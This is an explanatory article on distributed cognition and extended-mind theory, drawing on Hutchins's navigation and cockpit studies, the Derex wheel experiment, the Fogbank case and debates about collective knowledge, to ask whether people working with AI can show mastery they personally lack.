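# Distributed cognition and human-AI work: can a system show mastery when its people lack the expertise?

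## What do distributed cognition and mastery mean?

Distributed cognition is the view that thinking can take place across a whole system of people, tools and procedures, and that researchers should therefore study the system. The cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed the view from fieldwork aboard US Navy ships in the 1980s, and researchers have since applied it to airline cockpits, telephone hotlines, software teams and trauma care. Its central observation is that a group using instruments can do intellectual work that no member could do alone.

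The same observation now comes up for people who work with artificial intelligence (AI). Someone with no legal training can ask an AI system to draft a contract, and someone who cannot program can ask for working software. If the contract holds and the software runs, have the person and the AI together mastered law or programming, even though the person has not? The answer depends partly on evidence and partly on what "mastered" means when applied to a system. Checking the work is the hardest part, because an AI system sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and a person without expertise may have no way to tell.

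### From the mind to the system

Cognitive scientists traditionally ask how an individual mind represents information, and how those representations change, combine and move from one process to the next. Hutchins asks the same questions about an airliner's cockpit and crew in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, and about a ship's navigation team in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the book that set out this approach in full.

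In the book, Hutchins starts from the division of labour. How well a group exploits its surroundings depends on how it organises the work, not only on the abilities of each member. Hutchins holds that the same is true of thinking, and that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the members individually. But he also ran computer simulations of communicating groups and concluded that more communication is not always better.

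Navigation is the clearest example. One person can navigate a ship for most of a voyage. Near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre, the calculations may be too much for one person, so a team takes over. Bazerman (1996), in one of the separately signed reviews of the book in *Review Symposium*, describes how up to ten people fixed the position of the ship Hutchins calls the USS Palau, usually every three minutes.

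To fix the ship's position, an observer on each side sights landmarks on shore through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale in it. At the signal, the observer lines up the alidade with a landmark, say a lighthouse, and reads off its bearing, which is its direction in degrees. This turns a direction in space into a number, perhaps 052. The observer speaks the number into an intercom, and a recorder on the bridge writes it in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets the number on a hoey, a tool like a protractor, and draws a line at that angle through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line.

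A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship should be where the two cross. The team takes a third bearing because two lines will cross somewhere even if one is wrong. Three lines form a small triangle, and Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a bad bearing makes the triangle larger.

The direction between ship and lighthouse has passed through five forms: a sight picture, a reading on a scale, spoken words, written digits and a pencil line. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, Blomberg quotes Hutchins's summary that each change of form is a trivial task for the person who makes it, and that these tasks, done in the right order, compute the ship's position. The observer can treat the bearing as only three digits, but the plotter has to turn them back into a direction. Nobody is aware of everything going on at any one moment, though somebody aboard may still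 understand the whole procedure.

Tools matter in this account because they change the task. A navigator who wants to know the ship's speed could do the algebra on paper. It is easier to take two positions three minutes apart, measure the distance between them in yards and drop the last two digits, so that 1,500 yards means 15 knots. The rule works because a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards and three minutes is a twentieth of an hour:

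speed in knots ≈ (yards ÷ 2,000) × 20 = yards ÷ 100

A navigator can use the rule without knowing any of this. Hutchins argued in a 1990 chapter, summarised in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, that such tools turn the problem into a different one whose answer is easy to see, rather than amplifying a person's abilities.

Blomberg separates four claims that go under the name "distributed cognition", and a reader can accept some without the others. One is that researchers should study thinking by watching people at work, because laboratories give a poor idea of what minds are for. Another is that a system of people and tools computes, and that cognitive science should study it as a unit. A bolder claim is that a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the skull. The boldest is that the system has a kind of agency and can itself remember, perceive and reason. Studying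 how well people and AI perform together requires only the claim that the system is worth studying as a unit.

### Effects with and effects of a technology

If a tool changes the task, taking the tool away brings back the old task, and the person may be no better at it than before. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguish effects *with* a technology, which are gains in a person's performance while using it, from effects *of* a technology, which are changes that remain in the person afterwards. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, describes effects *of* a technology as durable residues that carry over to other work, and argues that effects *with* a computer program depend heavily on the setting, the user's goals and how mindfully the user engages with it.

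Neither effect can be inferred from the other. A student who writes essays with an AI system for a year may hand in much better essays, which is an effect "with" the AI. The student's ability to write without it may have improved, stayed level or got worse. To measure this effect "of" the AI, a teacher has to set an essay without it and compare the result with what the student could do a year earlier.

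Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, describes a student with well-organised notes on medieval history. Most theories of learning count only what is in the student's head, which Perkins calls the "person-solo". Perkins proposes to study the "person-plus" as well, the student together with the notebook. According to Perkins's equivalent access hypothesis, it makes no difference in principle whether knowledge is inside or outside the head, as long as it is available in a usable form when the student needs it.

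Perkins then makes an exception that is important for AI. Knowing a field takes facts and procedures, but it also takes what Perkins calls higher-order knowledge, which is how people in the field solve problems, justify claims and conduct inquiries. Perkins argues that this knowledge should mostly stay in people's heads because they use it almost continuously to decide what to do next, it changes slowly, it is compact enough to remember, and they need it in many different places. The last reason has weakened since 1993, because people can now carry an AI system on their phones. The point about continuous use is harder to dismiss, because someone who does not know what counts as a good argument in a field may not know when to ask for help.

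### Achievement, competence and orchestration

Hutchins argues in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that cognitive science made a category error by mistaking the properties of a person interacting with tools and other people for properties of the person alone. The same mistake is easy to make about work with AI. When an analyst and an AI system produce an excellent report, three different things could deserve the praise.

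| | Who has it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| What the system achieves | The people, the AI and their procedures together | Score the finished work |
| Internalised competence | One person | Take the AI away and score that person's work |
| Orchestration skill | One person | Give several people the same AI and the same tasks, and compare the results |

Internalised competence is the skill and knowledge that a person can use unaided. Orchestration skill is a person's skill at directing AI systems to do professional work by giving clear instructions, splitting a job into steps and choosing among outputs. Earlier tools called for similar skills. Perkins points out that students mostly used word processors to correct spelling and style, while experienced writers used them to restructure the text. Both groups had the same tool, and much of the difference came from knowing what to do with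 it.

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, contrasts "Internalized Mastery", the deep knowledge that builds up over years of practice, with "Distributed Mastery", which is proficiency in orchestrating AI systems. A practitioner may have the second with or without the first. Both belong to an individual, so the term "Distributed Mastery" can mislead readers who know Hutchins and expect it to describe a property of the whole system.

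Lovett proposes to measure Distributed Mastery partly by how accurately people complete tasks with AI, a score that describes the person and the AI jointly. If the AI would have done as well under almost anyone's direction, a high score reveals little about the person. Isolating each person's contribution requires comparing people who use the same AI.

### Four tests of mastery

One good report is not enough to establish mastery, whether a person or a system produced it. A chess player who wins one game may have been lucky, and a surgeon who can operate only when nothing unexpected happens is not a master. The four tests below apply this idea to systems. They are a working standard, not an established scale, and draw on the abilities that Hutchins and Seifert found in navigation teams.

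1. Reliability: the system gives correct results on the ordinary work of the field, over many cases.
2. Adaptation: it copes with new kinds of case, and keeps working when a part fails.
3. Repair: its people and tools find and correct the system's own errors before the errors do harm.
4. Renewal: it keeps its ability over time, as people leave, tools change and knowledge goes out of date.

The navigation teams show why reliability is not enough. Seifert and Hutchins found that every team they watched worked satisfactorily. The teams made surprisingly many mistakes but caught virtually all of them, so anyone who saw only the final positions would have guessed that they made few. A team that made few mistakes and had no means of catching any could have produced the same clean record, and the two teams would have looked identical until conditions got worse.

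Someone has to detect an error before anyone can repair it. According to Seifert and Hutchins, that person needs access to the error, some knowledge or expectation of the right result, enough attention to compare the two, and a perspective from which the discrepancy is visible. People under the stress of a high workload make more errors and have less attention to spare for other people's. After someone detects an error, somebody may have to work out its cause, and the person who made it will learn from the correction only if it explains what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins saw people give only a complaint as feedback when they were too busy to explain the error.

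Adaptation and renewal concern change. Hutchins describes the distribution of knowledge in the team as robust "in the face of individual component failure", and when equipment failed on the Palau, the team improvised a new way of working. On renewal, Seifert and Hutchins argue that any system of cooperative work must both produce its results and reproduce itself. Experienced people leave, and the novices who replace them can generally learn how to work with the others only on the job. A navigation team that trained nobody would therefore not last, even if it brought every ship safely into port.

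An invented case shows that a system can be reliable without being capable of adaptation, repair or renewal. Four clerks with no training in tax prepare returns with an AI system, using instructions that a former colleague wrote. For two years the returns are correct. Then the government changes the rules on home offices in the middle of the season. The AI continues to apply the old rules, and the clerks have no procedure for cases it cannot handle. The office sends out two hundred incorrect returns, which look exactly like correct ones, so nobody there notices. The tax authority finds the error months later. The clerks cannot rewrite the instructions because, after two years of using them, they still don't know why the instructions worked. The office passed the test of reliability for two years, but it failed the test of adaptation when the rules changed, of repair when the incorrect returns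 went out, and of renewal when the only person who could maintain the instructions left.

If the clerks had telephoned an accountant, the returns might have been correct, but the accountant would have been part of the system, which would then have included a human expert. The same goes for specialists at the AI company who correct the product when the law changes. Anyone who applies the tests has to decide first who and what is inside the system, and then count all of it. Otherwise they may conclude that nobody had the expertise when someone outside the office supplied it.

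None of the four tests requires perfection, because human professionals miss errors too, and a fair benchmark is the performance of competent practitioners in the same field. The tests also do not specify where the knowledge has to be, so a system could in principle pass them all whether one person has the expertise, several people share it or nobody has it.

### Surface and substantive validation

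Repair depends on checking, and Lovett distinguishes two kinds. Surface validation checks that an output is coherent, well formed and plausible, which takes little knowledge of the field. Substantive validation checks that the output is correct in its field, which includes finding errors that look plausible. Lovett's examples are code that runs properly but will be hard to maintain, and a financial risk assessment with correct mathematics but a bad assumption.

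A ship's bearing of 412 fails surface validation because a compass has only 360 degrees. A bearing of 250 for a lighthouse to the north-east passes surface validation but is wrong, and to catch the error someone has to think of the number as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that observers often did not do this. They just read the numbers off the scale and passed on errors they could have recognised, although they knew what the bearings were for. So a person can have the knowledge for substantive validation and still perform only surface validation.

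Lovett's definition of substantive validation is stricter than the one given here. It refers to errors that only independent expertise in the field can identify, and it requires internalised mastery. Under that definition, a person without expertise could never validate anything substantively, whatever an experiment found, and Lovett's claim that the use of AI depends on human expertise would be true partly by definition. It is better to define the check by what it establishes and leave open who or what performs it. In the position triangle, for example, a bearing that is ten degrees off looks normal in the log. Plotted with two others, it produces a large triangle, and anyone who knows that the triangle should be small can see that something is wrong, though not which bearing is wrong.

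## Did earlier systems work without anyone who understood the whole?

Long before AI, crews and factories relied on systems larger than any one worker. Studies of them show that some groups found a good way of working before their members could have described it. But the teams that caught their own mistakes included knowledgeable people, and when one American production process lost such people, the government needed years to get it working again.

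### What the navigators knew

Recent papers sometimes describe the navy ship as a system in which nobody knew enough to do the whole job. *Channels and Substrates* (2026), a paper on data analysis tools, states that no single crew member had all the knowledge navigation required. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a critique of chat interfaces, states that no single person held the complete representation needed to navigate safely.

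The first claim does not fit what Seifert and Hutchins observed. One person navigates alone for most of a voyage, so near a port that person lacks time and attention, but not necessarily knowledge. The second claim is easier to defend if it refers to a single moment, because even the senior sailors cannot follow everything at once.

The team members knew very different amounts. An observer only had to find the right landmark and report its bearing on time. Another sailor measured the depth of the water. The navigator and an assistant supervised everyone, interpreted the charts and logs, and compared the visual bearings with readings from radar and other instruments. According to Bazerman, experienced navigators also develop a physical sense of where the ship is and how it is moving, which can help them notice errors in the readings.

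Sailors picked up this knowledge by moving through the jobs. Novices gathered readings before learning to process them, so sailors moved up through the jobs in the same order that a bearing passed through the team. Anyone who received a faulty bearing had usually done the job that produced it and knew how it could go wrong. AcaWiki's summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter attributes the robustness of the team's work to this overlap in knowledge and to members' ability to see one another working and step in. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short summary of the ship study, says senior sailors could also take over a junior's task when necessary. Seifert and Hutchins point out that nobody seems to have planned the match between promotion and the flow of information, and that other systems may not have it.

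One of their examples shows how the experience helped. At noon a ship lay directly west of a harbour entrance, and a novice had to work out how much farther west it could go and still be back at 1600. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. This was the farthest point from which the ship could return in four hours, but it left no time to get there. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected.

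Suppose the ship was already an hour from harbour at noon. It needs one of its four hours to cover that distance on the way home, and it can spend half of the remaining three going west, so the right answer is an hour and a half. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that the novice first solved a more familiar problem, how far the ship was from a given place. An expert who recognises this can explain the mistake as well as correct it.

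Some ships go further and assign a qualified navigator, the evaluator, whose only job is to watch for errors. If the evaluator helped with the calculations instead, the team might make fewer errors, but it would also risk catching fewer of them.

### After the gyrocompass failed

The Palau's team faced its hardest test when an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship entered harbour. A gyrocompass finds true north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet, and the observers' bearing scales depended on it. Without it, an observer could measure only the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and a landmark.

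To get a true bearing from a relative one, a navigator adds the heading shown by the magnetic compass and two corrections. Deviation corrects for the magnetism of the ship itself, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north in that part of the world:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

If the relative bearing is 100 degrees, the heading 30, the deviation 2 and the variation 13, the true bearing is their sum, 145 degrees. Working through the whole formula for each of three landmarks takes nine additions. If the ship holds its heading, it is quicker to add the last three terms once and then add the result to each relative bearing, which takes five additions in total. A team can also divide the additions among its members in many ways, some much better than others.

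*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how the team searched rather chaotically through different ways of calculating and of dividing the work before it settled into a stable routine. In hindsight, the routine looked like something a good designer might have produced. Some of it came from conscious thought, but the division of mental labour arose as individuals adjusted to what they saw as the demands of their own tasks. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did, although they may have learned it afterwards.

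Two people can improve their division of labour without either of them comparing it with the alternatives. For example, a recorder might keep asking the plotter for the corrected heading, and the plotter might start to supply it without being asked. The recorder then has less to add up and asks for the next thing sooner. In a later project, *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins went back to the video recordings with the hypothesis that the way navigators used their bodies also helped the team to adapt.

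The sociologically minded critic Graham Button would object to calling this a discovery by the organisation. In a *Book Review* (1997) of *Cognition in the Wild*, Button praises the description of the navigators' work but argues that it would lose nothing if all the cognitive vocabulary were removed. Sociologists already had their own explanations of how people coordinate. But even if Button is right about how to describe the event, the group still reached a good arrangement that no member had designed.

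The sailors were also trained. Somebody had to know that a magnetic heading needs correcting, because the team could not have learned the local variation just by adjusting to one another. The sailors lacked an overview of their own organisation but knew plenty about navigation, so the case provides little evidence about whether people without knowledge of navigation could have adapted as well.

### What pilots still have to know

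In an airliner's cockpit, the equipment stores more of the information that the crew would otherwise have to remember. An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so before landing the crew extends panels called slats and flaps, which let the wings produce enough lift at low speed. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. If the crew slows down too much before changing the setting, the aircraft may stall, meaning that the wings stop producing enough lift and it drops. Extending the panels at too high a speed puts a heavy load on them.

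Hutchins explains how pilots of the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, manage their speed before landing without calculating anything or keeping the numbers in their heads. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display and opens a booklet to the card for that weight. The card for 122,000 pounds gives a minimum of 227 knots with the wing slats and flaps retracted, a minimum of 177 knots with the slats extended, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. Both pilots then slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials. During the approach, the flying pilot calls for the next wing setting as the needle nears a bug, and the other pilot moves the lever.

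The two pilots compare their dials with each other and with the card, which should reveal a misplaced speed bug. This will not reveal a card for the wrong weight, because both dials would match it. To catch that error, a pilot has to compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display, just a few inches above the card's usual place. Pilots may also compare the speeds with those they remember as typical for an aircraft of that weight, a form of substantive validation that depends on experience.

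Even with the equipment, the pilots had to know which wing setting each bug stood for, because the dial did not show it. They did not need to know how the speeds on the cards had been worked out. But the people who worked them out also belong to the system, under the rule that counts everyone who supplies expertise.

Pilots also used the equipment in ways its designers had not planned. An orange bug marks the target speed for landing, and its base is about ten knots wide. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. Instead of subtracting one speed from another, that pilot can check whether the needle points at any part of the bug. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the airspeed indicator in the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width of the base. The draughtsmen had made it easy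 to find but narrow enough not to hide more than one large mark on the scale.

Hutchins observed crews on more than 100 flights and never saw one fail to work out and set the speeds. That is good evidence of reliability on one task. But Hutchins describes a somewhat stylised landing approach based on an airline's manual, and does not measure how often the checks caught an error or how crews coped when the equipment failed.

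### Did Hutchins say that somebody has to understand?

According to Lovett, Hutchins's study of navigation showed that effective coordination requires people who understand what the system is doing and why, not just how to operate it. Lovett uses this reading to argue for the validation tether, the claim that people need internalised competence to use AI well. The studies support part of it.

The evidence from earlier systems supports Lovett best on mistakes. A person can detect an error just by knowing what the right result should look like, such as a small triangle on the chart. To work out the cause, they also have to see how someone else went wrong, as the experienced sailor did with the trip back to harbour. Training novices requires the same ability.

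Lovett's sentence is about coordination, and there the evidence points the other way. Observers worked smoothly with the plotter while treating a bearing as three digits, and the team found its new division of labour before anybody could describe it. The Palau had knowledgeable people aboard, so its case can't show that a team without them would fail. The navigation studies better support the claim that expertise helps people find, explain and prevent mistakes than a general rule that coordination depends on understanding.

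### A wheel that improved without being understood

A laboratory experiment can come closer to a system with no experts. Many anthropologists think people developed bows and kayaks by reasoning about cause and effect. Others think each generation kept small improvements without knowing why they worked. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the second idea in a 2019 experiment, which Scientific American covered in *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*.

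The participants, students at French universities, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. Two things determined its speed. The wheel is easier to spin when the weights are close to the hub, and it can get a better start when they are placed unevenly, making one side heavier. The best wheels combined the two.

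The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and then passed the last two wheels, with their scores, to the next student. Pay depended on a student's own results and on those of the next student. After the five attempts, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first.

The wheels' average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time to cover the track from about 29 seconds to about 25. This closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first students' speed and the maximum possible, about 154 metres an hour. The students' understanding did not improve, with an average score of 4.60 out of ten for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

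In another 14 chains, the students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and hand it on. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding barely changed. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 students who inherited one received a theory that covered both factors. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

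Olivier Morin, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, told Scientific American that the study was flawlessly executed but did not rule out a role for causal reasoning. The students did not tinker at random, and they avoided wheels that were bad on both counts. Derex and colleagues accept that human intelligence plays some part. François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) challenged the study more directly in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding increased along with wheel speed. The safest conclusion is that a chain of people can improve a device that they understand poorly. It is still unclear whether their understanding normally stays the same as the device improves.

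The set-up also made improvement unusually easy. A timer showed the students within half a minute how fast each wheel was, which was exactly what they wanted to improve. The track never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the chains could cope with a new one.

### Know-how that left with its holders

Students could preserve the wheels without an expert because the next student could see where every weight was. Much professional knowledge is harder to hand over because it is tacit, meaning know-how that people have not put into words or diagrams. One example is a sense of which small departures from a procedure matter.

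In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that written information was not enough to sustain nuclear weapons design. If design stopped and the designers had no successors to teach, a country that started again would have to reinvent some of what they knew, even if it still had their documents. Designers have a professional interest in presenting their judgement as irreplaceable, so their recollections need some support from other evidence.

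The case of Fogbank, the code name of a material in certain American nuclear warheads, suggests that a system can depend on its people's expertise. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more two decades later to refurbish old warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who had made it had retired or left. The refurbishment ran at least a year late and cost about $69 million more than planned.

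Los Alamos National Laboratory described a further surprise in its own journal the same year. After the new team reconstructed the old process, the product still fell short. The cause was a feature of the original process that the original workers hadn't known was essential. The old factory had worked well for years without anyone fully understanding why. Its staff's experience had kept the process going, but even perfect records of what they knew would have left out something important.

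### How these systems did on the four tests

The four cases give different results on reliability, adaptation, repair and renewal, and individual skill did a different job in each.

| | Reliability | Adaptation | Repair | Renewal | What individual skill did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation team | Passed | Passed when the gyrocompass failed | Passed | Passed, with seniors training novices | Found and explained errors, and supplied the knowledge needed to adapt |
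| Cockpit crew | Passed on the task studied | Not tested | Many checks, success rate not measured | Not tested | Gave the markers their meaning and judged whether speeds were plausible |
| Wheel chains | Speeds rose, consistency on other tasks not tested | Not tested | Passed for faults that the timer revealed | Passed over five students | Kept the search away from the worst designs |
| Fogbank production | Passed in the 1980s | Not known | Not known | Failed | Kept a poorly recorded process working |

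Only the navigation team has evidence of passing all four, and its members' knowledge also overlapped the most. That does not prove the shared knowledge was necessary, since nobody ran the same ship with a crew that lacked it. The wheel chains show that people can do without much understanding when the result of each attempt is quick and hard to misread. But a ship's navigators might have had no unmistakable sign of a wrong position until the ship ran aground.

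## Can a system know or understand what none of its members does?

Each chain of students in the wheel experiment ended with a fast wheel that its members could not fully explain. Did the chain know how to build fast wheels? Some philosophers think a group, or a group with its equipment, can literally know things that no member knows. Others think only individual people know anything, and that colleagues and instruments just help them. The dispute is older than generative AI, but most of the arguments apply to generative AI too.

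### Knowledge, understanding and skill

Someone who has mastered a field knows its facts, understands why they are true, and can do its work. These usually go together in a person but may not in a system.

On most philosophical accounts, people know something only if they believe it, it is true, and they did not get it right just by luck. Understanding also requires them to grasp how the facts depend on one another. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. A young child whose parent explains this knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, having no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

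Skill can exist without much knowledge or understanding, as it did in the wheel experiment. Conversely, a medical textbook contains a great deal of information about appendicitis but can't remove an appendix. So an argument that a system has knowledge doesn't show that it has understanding or skill.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, start from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including the time to choose the button. They also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, most people would count that as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant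 and the button except location. They propose what philosophers now call the parity principle, that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

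A critic can say that only conscious thoughts are beliefs, so Otto has no belief until he reads the entry. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga would then have had no belief either until she recalled the address. The philosopher Gertler accepts this and concludes that stored beliefs are not strictly part of the mind. This view has a serious drawback, because almost everything an expert has learned would fall outside the expert's mind whenever the expert was thinking about something else.

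If Otto's notebook can hold his beliefs, perhaps an AI system can hold its user's beliefs. The expertise would then belong to the user, whose mind would extend to include the AI system, and not to a larger system. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* likewise separates extended-mind theory, which concerns one person's cognitive system, from distributed cognition. Clark keeps the person at the centre, calling cognition "organism centered even when it is not organism bound" (quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*).

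### Is a connected tool part of the mind?

In a chapter of Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010), Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa criticize Clark and Chalmers for concluding that a notebook is part of Otto's thinking because the two are coupled, meaning that each affects the other. They joke that, by this reasoning, a pencil coupled to a mathematician would think that two and two make four. Many things affect thinking without being part of it. Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, gives the example of the sun, which lets people see but is not part of their visual system.

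Adams and Aizawa also argue that thoughts have meaning of their own, whereas the marks in the notebook have meaning only because people give it to them. They add that human memory has patterns the notebook does not share, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

Clark replies in the same collection that nobody thinks the pencil can do arithmetic. A single neuron can't do arithmetic either, but it is part of a brain that can. His test is whether the part plays the right role in the whole.

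This answers the joke, and it also means an AI system can be part of somebody's thinking without understanding anything. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) likewise separates the question of whether a resource understands from the role it plays for its user. But Adams and Aizawa are right that a connection is not enough, so anyone who says a tool is part of a mind has to specify the role that makes it so.

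### Does generative AI meet the original conditions?

Clark and Chalmers describe four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case. They were unsure whether the last one is necessary.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An AI system's answer in a field the user doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting it | Met | Met by some heavy users |
| The information is easy to get | Met | Usually met |
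| Otto accepts the information automatically | Met | Met only if the user doesn't check |
| The information is there because Otto once accepted it | Met | Not met, because the user has never seen it before |

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of their conditions for being part of a user's mind, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Phones and AI systems have since made access easy, but trust is still a problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto does not fact-check his notebook, whereas a careful user should not accept an AI system's answers automatically. They conclude that people who use a language model well are consulting it, not extending their minds with it. A careless user comes closer to meeting the trust condition.

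In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold prefer the looser idea of an "AI extender", which they define as something coupled to a person that improves their thinking, and whose benefit disappears when it is taken away. Someone who hands over a whole novel and gets back a translation has outsourced the work, which does not count as extension. If the same person knows a little of both languages, lets the system translate the easy sentences and corrects those that make no sense, the system can become an extender. Under this definition, people who lack expertise are the least likely to have their minds extended, because they tend to hand over the whole job.

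Another difficulty is that a notebook returns only what somebody put into it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare generative AI to clay that shapes itself by anticipating the potter's movements. The older conditions assumed that all purposeful activity came from the person, so a tool that worked smoothly was carrying out the person's intentions. With generative AI, smooth operation may mean that the system is directing the work. They consider such work closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same as either.

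In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the store extended the model, as the notebook extends Otto. They concluded that it did not, because the model could already answer some of the questions without the store, and a separate program, rather than the model, started each search. Neither obstacle applies to a person who asks an AI system about an unfamiliar field. But who starts the process becomes a question again when an AI agent decides for itself what to look up and do.

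Clark (2025) holds in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* that it is human nature to build hybrid thinking systems from whatever is available. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", habits of judging which outside contributions to accept. Such habits fit poorly with automatic acceptance. The original conditions therefore suit a user's own notes, retrieved by an AI system, better than expert answers the user is seeing for the first time.

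Even a system that met every condition might be wrong. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote down that the museum is on 51st Street. On their view, the twin believes this and walks there. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies the idea to delusions that people form with generative AI, and treats distribution as a matter of degree. A mind that extends into an AI system would include the system's errors as well as its knowledge.

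### Who knows the results of team science?

Scientists often depend on one another in ways that make it hard to say who knows the result. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an experiment that measured the lifetime of charm particles. The paper reporting the result had 99 authors. They had to build equipment, modify an accelerator and analyse the data, and no single physicist had the time or expertise to do it all.

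If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, none of the 99 physicists knew how long the particles last. Hardwig rejects that conclusion because it would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge. On his view, either a physicist can know the result by trusting colleagues who have the rest of the evidence, or the community knows it although no member does.

To gain knowledge by trusting colleagues, a physicist needs good reasons to believe that they have good reasons for their claims. These chains of trust normally end with a person who has seen the evidence, but when someone relies on an AI system, the chain may end with a machine. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) takes up Hardwig's point that trust depends on character as well as competence. It proposes that a trustworthy AI agent should be competent, make testable claims and behave honestly,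 and that institutions should provide ways to trace and verify its claims. A user who had good evidence of all this might know that an answer was correct without being able to judge it.

In a 2010 paper on social knowing, Alexander Bird argues that a community can know something that none of its members knows. He imagines a Dr N. who publishes a discovery in a journal. Years later, Dr N. has died, and the few people who read the article have died or forgotten it. Another scientist then finds it through an index and uses the result. Bird argues that science knew the result all along, because the literature does for a community what memory does for a person. In *Knowing science* (2022), he argues that this kind of social knowledge is the aim of science as a whole.

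A critic may say that an unread article is only something a person could gain knowledge from. Bird can reply much as Clark and Chalmers do about Inga, who still holds a belief when she is not thinking about it. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how similar a library is to a memory, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

But Dr N. once understood the discovery, and other experts reviewed it. The physicists, too, had an expert for each part of their experiment. De Ridder, another defender of collective knowledge, uses the term when scientists depend on one another so strongly that only a group can justify the result. All three arguments concern expertise that is divided among many people or that somebody used to have, so none shows that a group can know something when no person ever had the relevant expertise.

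An older example comes closer. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables. A few leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and a small group of skilled calculators turned them into simple sums for 60 to 80 other people to do. Charles Babbage, the English designer of early computing machines, wrote that nine-tenths of these workers knew no arithmetic beyond adding and subtracting, and that they were usually more accurate than those who knew more. Shieber's *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* uses Babbage's account to argue that the grounds for a belief can be spread across a group. The workers didn't need to understand the tables, but the project still depended on the mathematicians who designed it.

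### Distributed thinking without distributed knowledge

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, accepted distributed cognition but rejected distributed knowledge, most directly in *Distributed Cognition without Distributed Knowing* (2007). His main example is the Hubble Space Telescope. He counts the telescope, the satellites that relay its signals, the computers on the ground and the scientists as one cognitive system because they all help to produce its pictures. But in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition* (2003), he sees no need for a special kind of distributed knowledge beyond what people know collectively. Someone with a desktop computer can quickly multiply two ten-digit numbers, but it would be odd to say that the person and the computer together remember the answer or regret forgetting it. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, Giere holds that only the navigator,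 and perhaps an assistant, at first knows where the navigation team's ship is.

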